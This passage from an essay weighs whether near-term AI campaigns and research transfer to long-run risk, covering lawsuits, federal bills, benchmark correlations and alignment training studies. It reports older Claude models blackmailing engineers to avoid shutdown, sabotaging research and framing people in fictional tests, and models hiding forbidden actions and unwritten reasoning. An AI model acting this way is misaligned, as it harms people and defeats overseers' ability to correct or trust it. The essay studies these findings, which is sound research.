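Lawsuits offer better evidence of transfer. According to Hashim and Irwin, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 followed a consumer protection template from New Mexico's case against Meta. The states thus reused a legal method from a case against a social media company in lawsuits that also complain about hacking by AI agents. Arkansas's request for outside monitoring of OpenAI's safeguards is about as close to long-run risk as a consumer lawsuit could get. Courts have not yet granted any of the states' requests. The hacks also gave the states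 a separate reason to sue, so they might have found a way to do so without the Meta case.

Incident reporting can also come from national security policy rather than from campaigns about jobs and children. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting that same week. Hashim and Irwin report that it ordered a study of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and assigned an official to set up ways to report incidents. If governments will adopt the most transferable rules for security reasons anyway, near-term campaigns deserve less credit for them.

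Rules can also compete directly. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft of a federal AI bill written by Anthropic (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). He calls the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, which it was based on. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he doubts that it was clearly better than nothing. Bargains like this can make transfer negative. A federal law that gained votes by protecting children could override stricter state rules on advanced models, and a federal law on advanced models could override state protections for children. Counting the laws that a campaign helped to pass would miss these losses.

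A fairer test of policy transfer would follow many states for several years to see whether those that passed chatbot laws were more likely to pass rules on advanced AI later. States whose legislators favor regulation will tend to pass both, so the most useful comparison would be between states where a chatbot bill passed and states where one failed, in both cases by only a vote or two.

### Transfer in technical research

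Money and public concern also support technical research, where the premise about transfer is that work on today's models reduces long-run risk. Such work might reduce that risk a great deal, or it might only make today's products better.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that much of what counted as safety progress was probably just general progress. They gave each of several dozen language models an overall ability score, based on tests of things like mathematics and general knowledge, and checked how closely the models' rankings on safety tests matched their rankings on ability. The correlation was 82% for a test of ethical knowledge and 81% for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. That is about as high as the correlation between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. A company could raise its scores on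 those safety tests just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as safety research.

Research on near-term harms did fairly well by this measure. Three tests of social bias had correlations with model capability between −37% and 33%, so making models more capable did not reliably fix bias. The correlations were 78% and 89% for the two tests associated with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scalable oversight is a favourite topic of people who worry about superintelligent AI, so work that researchers describe as preparation for long-run risk can add very little beyond ordinary progress in capabilities.

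A low correlation with capability means that progress on bias takes separate work, but it doesn't show that this work would help prevent extinction. Nor does a high correlation make a property worthless. If more capable models really did become more honest without separate work, that would be good news, and money for honesty research could go elsewhere. The negative correlations were more worrying. For example, sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable (a correlation of −67%).

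Later work suggests that researchers can fix such problems without simply making models more capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten existing problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the problems while mostly preserving general ability. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

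That is real transfer, but only between similar problems. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public tests for them already exist. They contrast these problems with tasks such as scalable oversight, where people can't easily tell whether a solution works. Long-run risk depends heavily on tasks of that kind. The result also affects the premise that effort is limited, because if AI can handle well-understood problems with little human effort, researchers have more time for the others.

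How far training carries over to new situations depends on details that funders would not see in a project's title. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a failure that resembles a small-scale loss of control. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes.

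The obvious remedy, training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which it behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of why the good behaviour was right reduced it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this material reduced it to about 1%. But the training did not improve the model's behaviour in broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this approach risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. In the report's model, such training could have negative transfer.

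A very different kind of material worked better. It consisted of conversations in which the model advised a person with an ethical dilemma, so the model never faced the dilemma itself. This material achieved the same reduction on the original scenarios with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the broader audits. Giving good advice is an everyday use of a chatbot, so here near-term work also helped with a problem much closer to long-run risk.

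Even here, the transfer depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models can go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Transfer can therefore vary within a type of research, so whether "near-term work" transfers is too broad a question to have a single answer.

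Seven months later, another team at Anthropic gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that worked best, and they also found that most of their first attempts generalised poorly.

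Research meant to help soon does not have to focus on near-term harms. Lindsey's team spent years trying to explain completely how AI models work, but now concentrates on research that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons for the change are about losing control of AI, though it could look like the preference for quick results that people worried about long-run risk criticize. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may no longer reveal what they are planning. Some models have also already hacked real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions.

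Whether the change is wise depends mostly on when the danger arrives. If Paul Christiano is right that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, a project that needs ten years will be too late. If advanced AI arrives around 2050, giving up a ten-year project for quick results could be a serious mistake. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar choice in 2025. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems it could work on directly, with experiments to measure progress. In a comment on the paper, one reader objects that this kind of reasoning steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would be used.

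The hardest part of transfer to test is whether methods that work on present models will work on much more capable ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) argues that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but he remains very worried about future ones. Someone who expected today's methods to transfer completely would have no reason to hold both views. Success on models 4.7 times as large is encouraging, but a future model that understood its training and tried to resist it would pose a different kind of problem.

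### Whether campaigners may lead with a reason that is not their own

Near-term framing raises a moral question even if it works, because a campaigner who is deeply worried about extinction may spend most of their time talking about homework and chatbots.

Campaigning about near-term harms need not be dishonest, even for people who mainly fear extinction. A doctor who mainly wants to prevent a heart attack may tell a vain patient that exercise will improve his looks. The claim is true, the patient gets what he was promised, and he probably wouldn't feel cheated if he learned the doctor's main reason. Most people who fear extinction also care about suicidal teenagers, and nobody has to list every reason for a policy in order of importance.

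A campaign about near-term harms becomes dishonest when its supporters would object if they knew its larger aim. Suppose a parent signs a petition for independent testing of chatbots that children use. If the organisers want the same testing office to examine advanced models later, the parent has still got what they asked for. But if the bill does almost nothing for children and mainly restricts research the parent has never heard of, the organisers have used the signature for something else. Denying the larger aim when a journalist asks would be worse.

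A campaign that uses a family's grief has to meet an even higher standard. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes the idea of an AI leading a child to suicide as striking an emotional note of "rare, shrill purity". The paper takes the deaths seriously and is open about its strategy, since anyone can read it. But a bereaved parent who read that phrase might reasonably wonder whether the campaigners cared about the child or about the story's emotional effect.

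Being open about a campaign's strategy in a research paper also doesn't inform people who see only the campaign's leaflets. Opponents can quote the paper to those people, which could seriously damage their trust in the campaigners. Voters can check whether chatbots have harmed children by reading court documents, but almost none can check whether advanced AI might escape human control, so they have to trust the people who say so. If those people turn out to have chosen their last message for effect, voters have a reason to suspect the next one.

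The model can include the risk that exposure will reduce a campaign's support. Suppose the campaign about jobs and children has 40% transfer and no crowding out, so it produces 100 useful units and the extinction campaign produces 80. A 30% chance that exposure will destroy half the first campaign's support lowers its expected total to 85, which is still slightly more than 80. A 50% chance lowers it to 75, and the extinction campaign does better. These figures leave out any damage to other groups that campaign openly about extinction.

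In October 2026, the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published an exposé of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown through a network of political funds, charities and research groups. All campaigns organise to change policy, so the accusation would matter much more if the article showed that people had hidden their aims.

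Being candid doesn't prevent such attacks either. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked the same movement for promoting AI "doom", a view its members express openly. Critics of the administration call the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. Campaigners risk exposure if they hide their fear of extinction and ridicule if they announce it. The balance between these risks has probably changed now that most Americans share some of the fear.

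One alternative is to campaign openly about extinction, as ControlAI does. The home page of its *Superintelligent AI* opens by saying that top experts consider AI an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war, then calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The page also links to a *Guardian* article from December 2025 about scores of British parliamentarians joining a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. A campaign chooses which coverage to display, and politicians who sign a statement may do nothing else. Still, the parliamentarians' involvement is hard to reconcile with the view that talk of extinction can't win political support.

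Campaigners could also give both reasons at once, saying that AI companies have already failed to protect children and are building systems they may not be able to control. Opponents would then have little to expose. The climate experiments suggest that this might also reduce crowding out, since supporters would know from the start that a chatbot law deals with only part of the problem. It might put off some parents who find talk of extinction absurd, though nobody seems to have measured how many. An experiment could ask people to sign a real petition for independent testing of chatbots, telling a random half beforehand that its organisers are mainly worried about human extinction. The difference between the halves would show how many signatures campaigners lose by disclosing this at the start. Researchers could tell some of the others only after they had signed, and then let them withdraw,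 to measure how many signatures campaigners lose when the motive comes out later.
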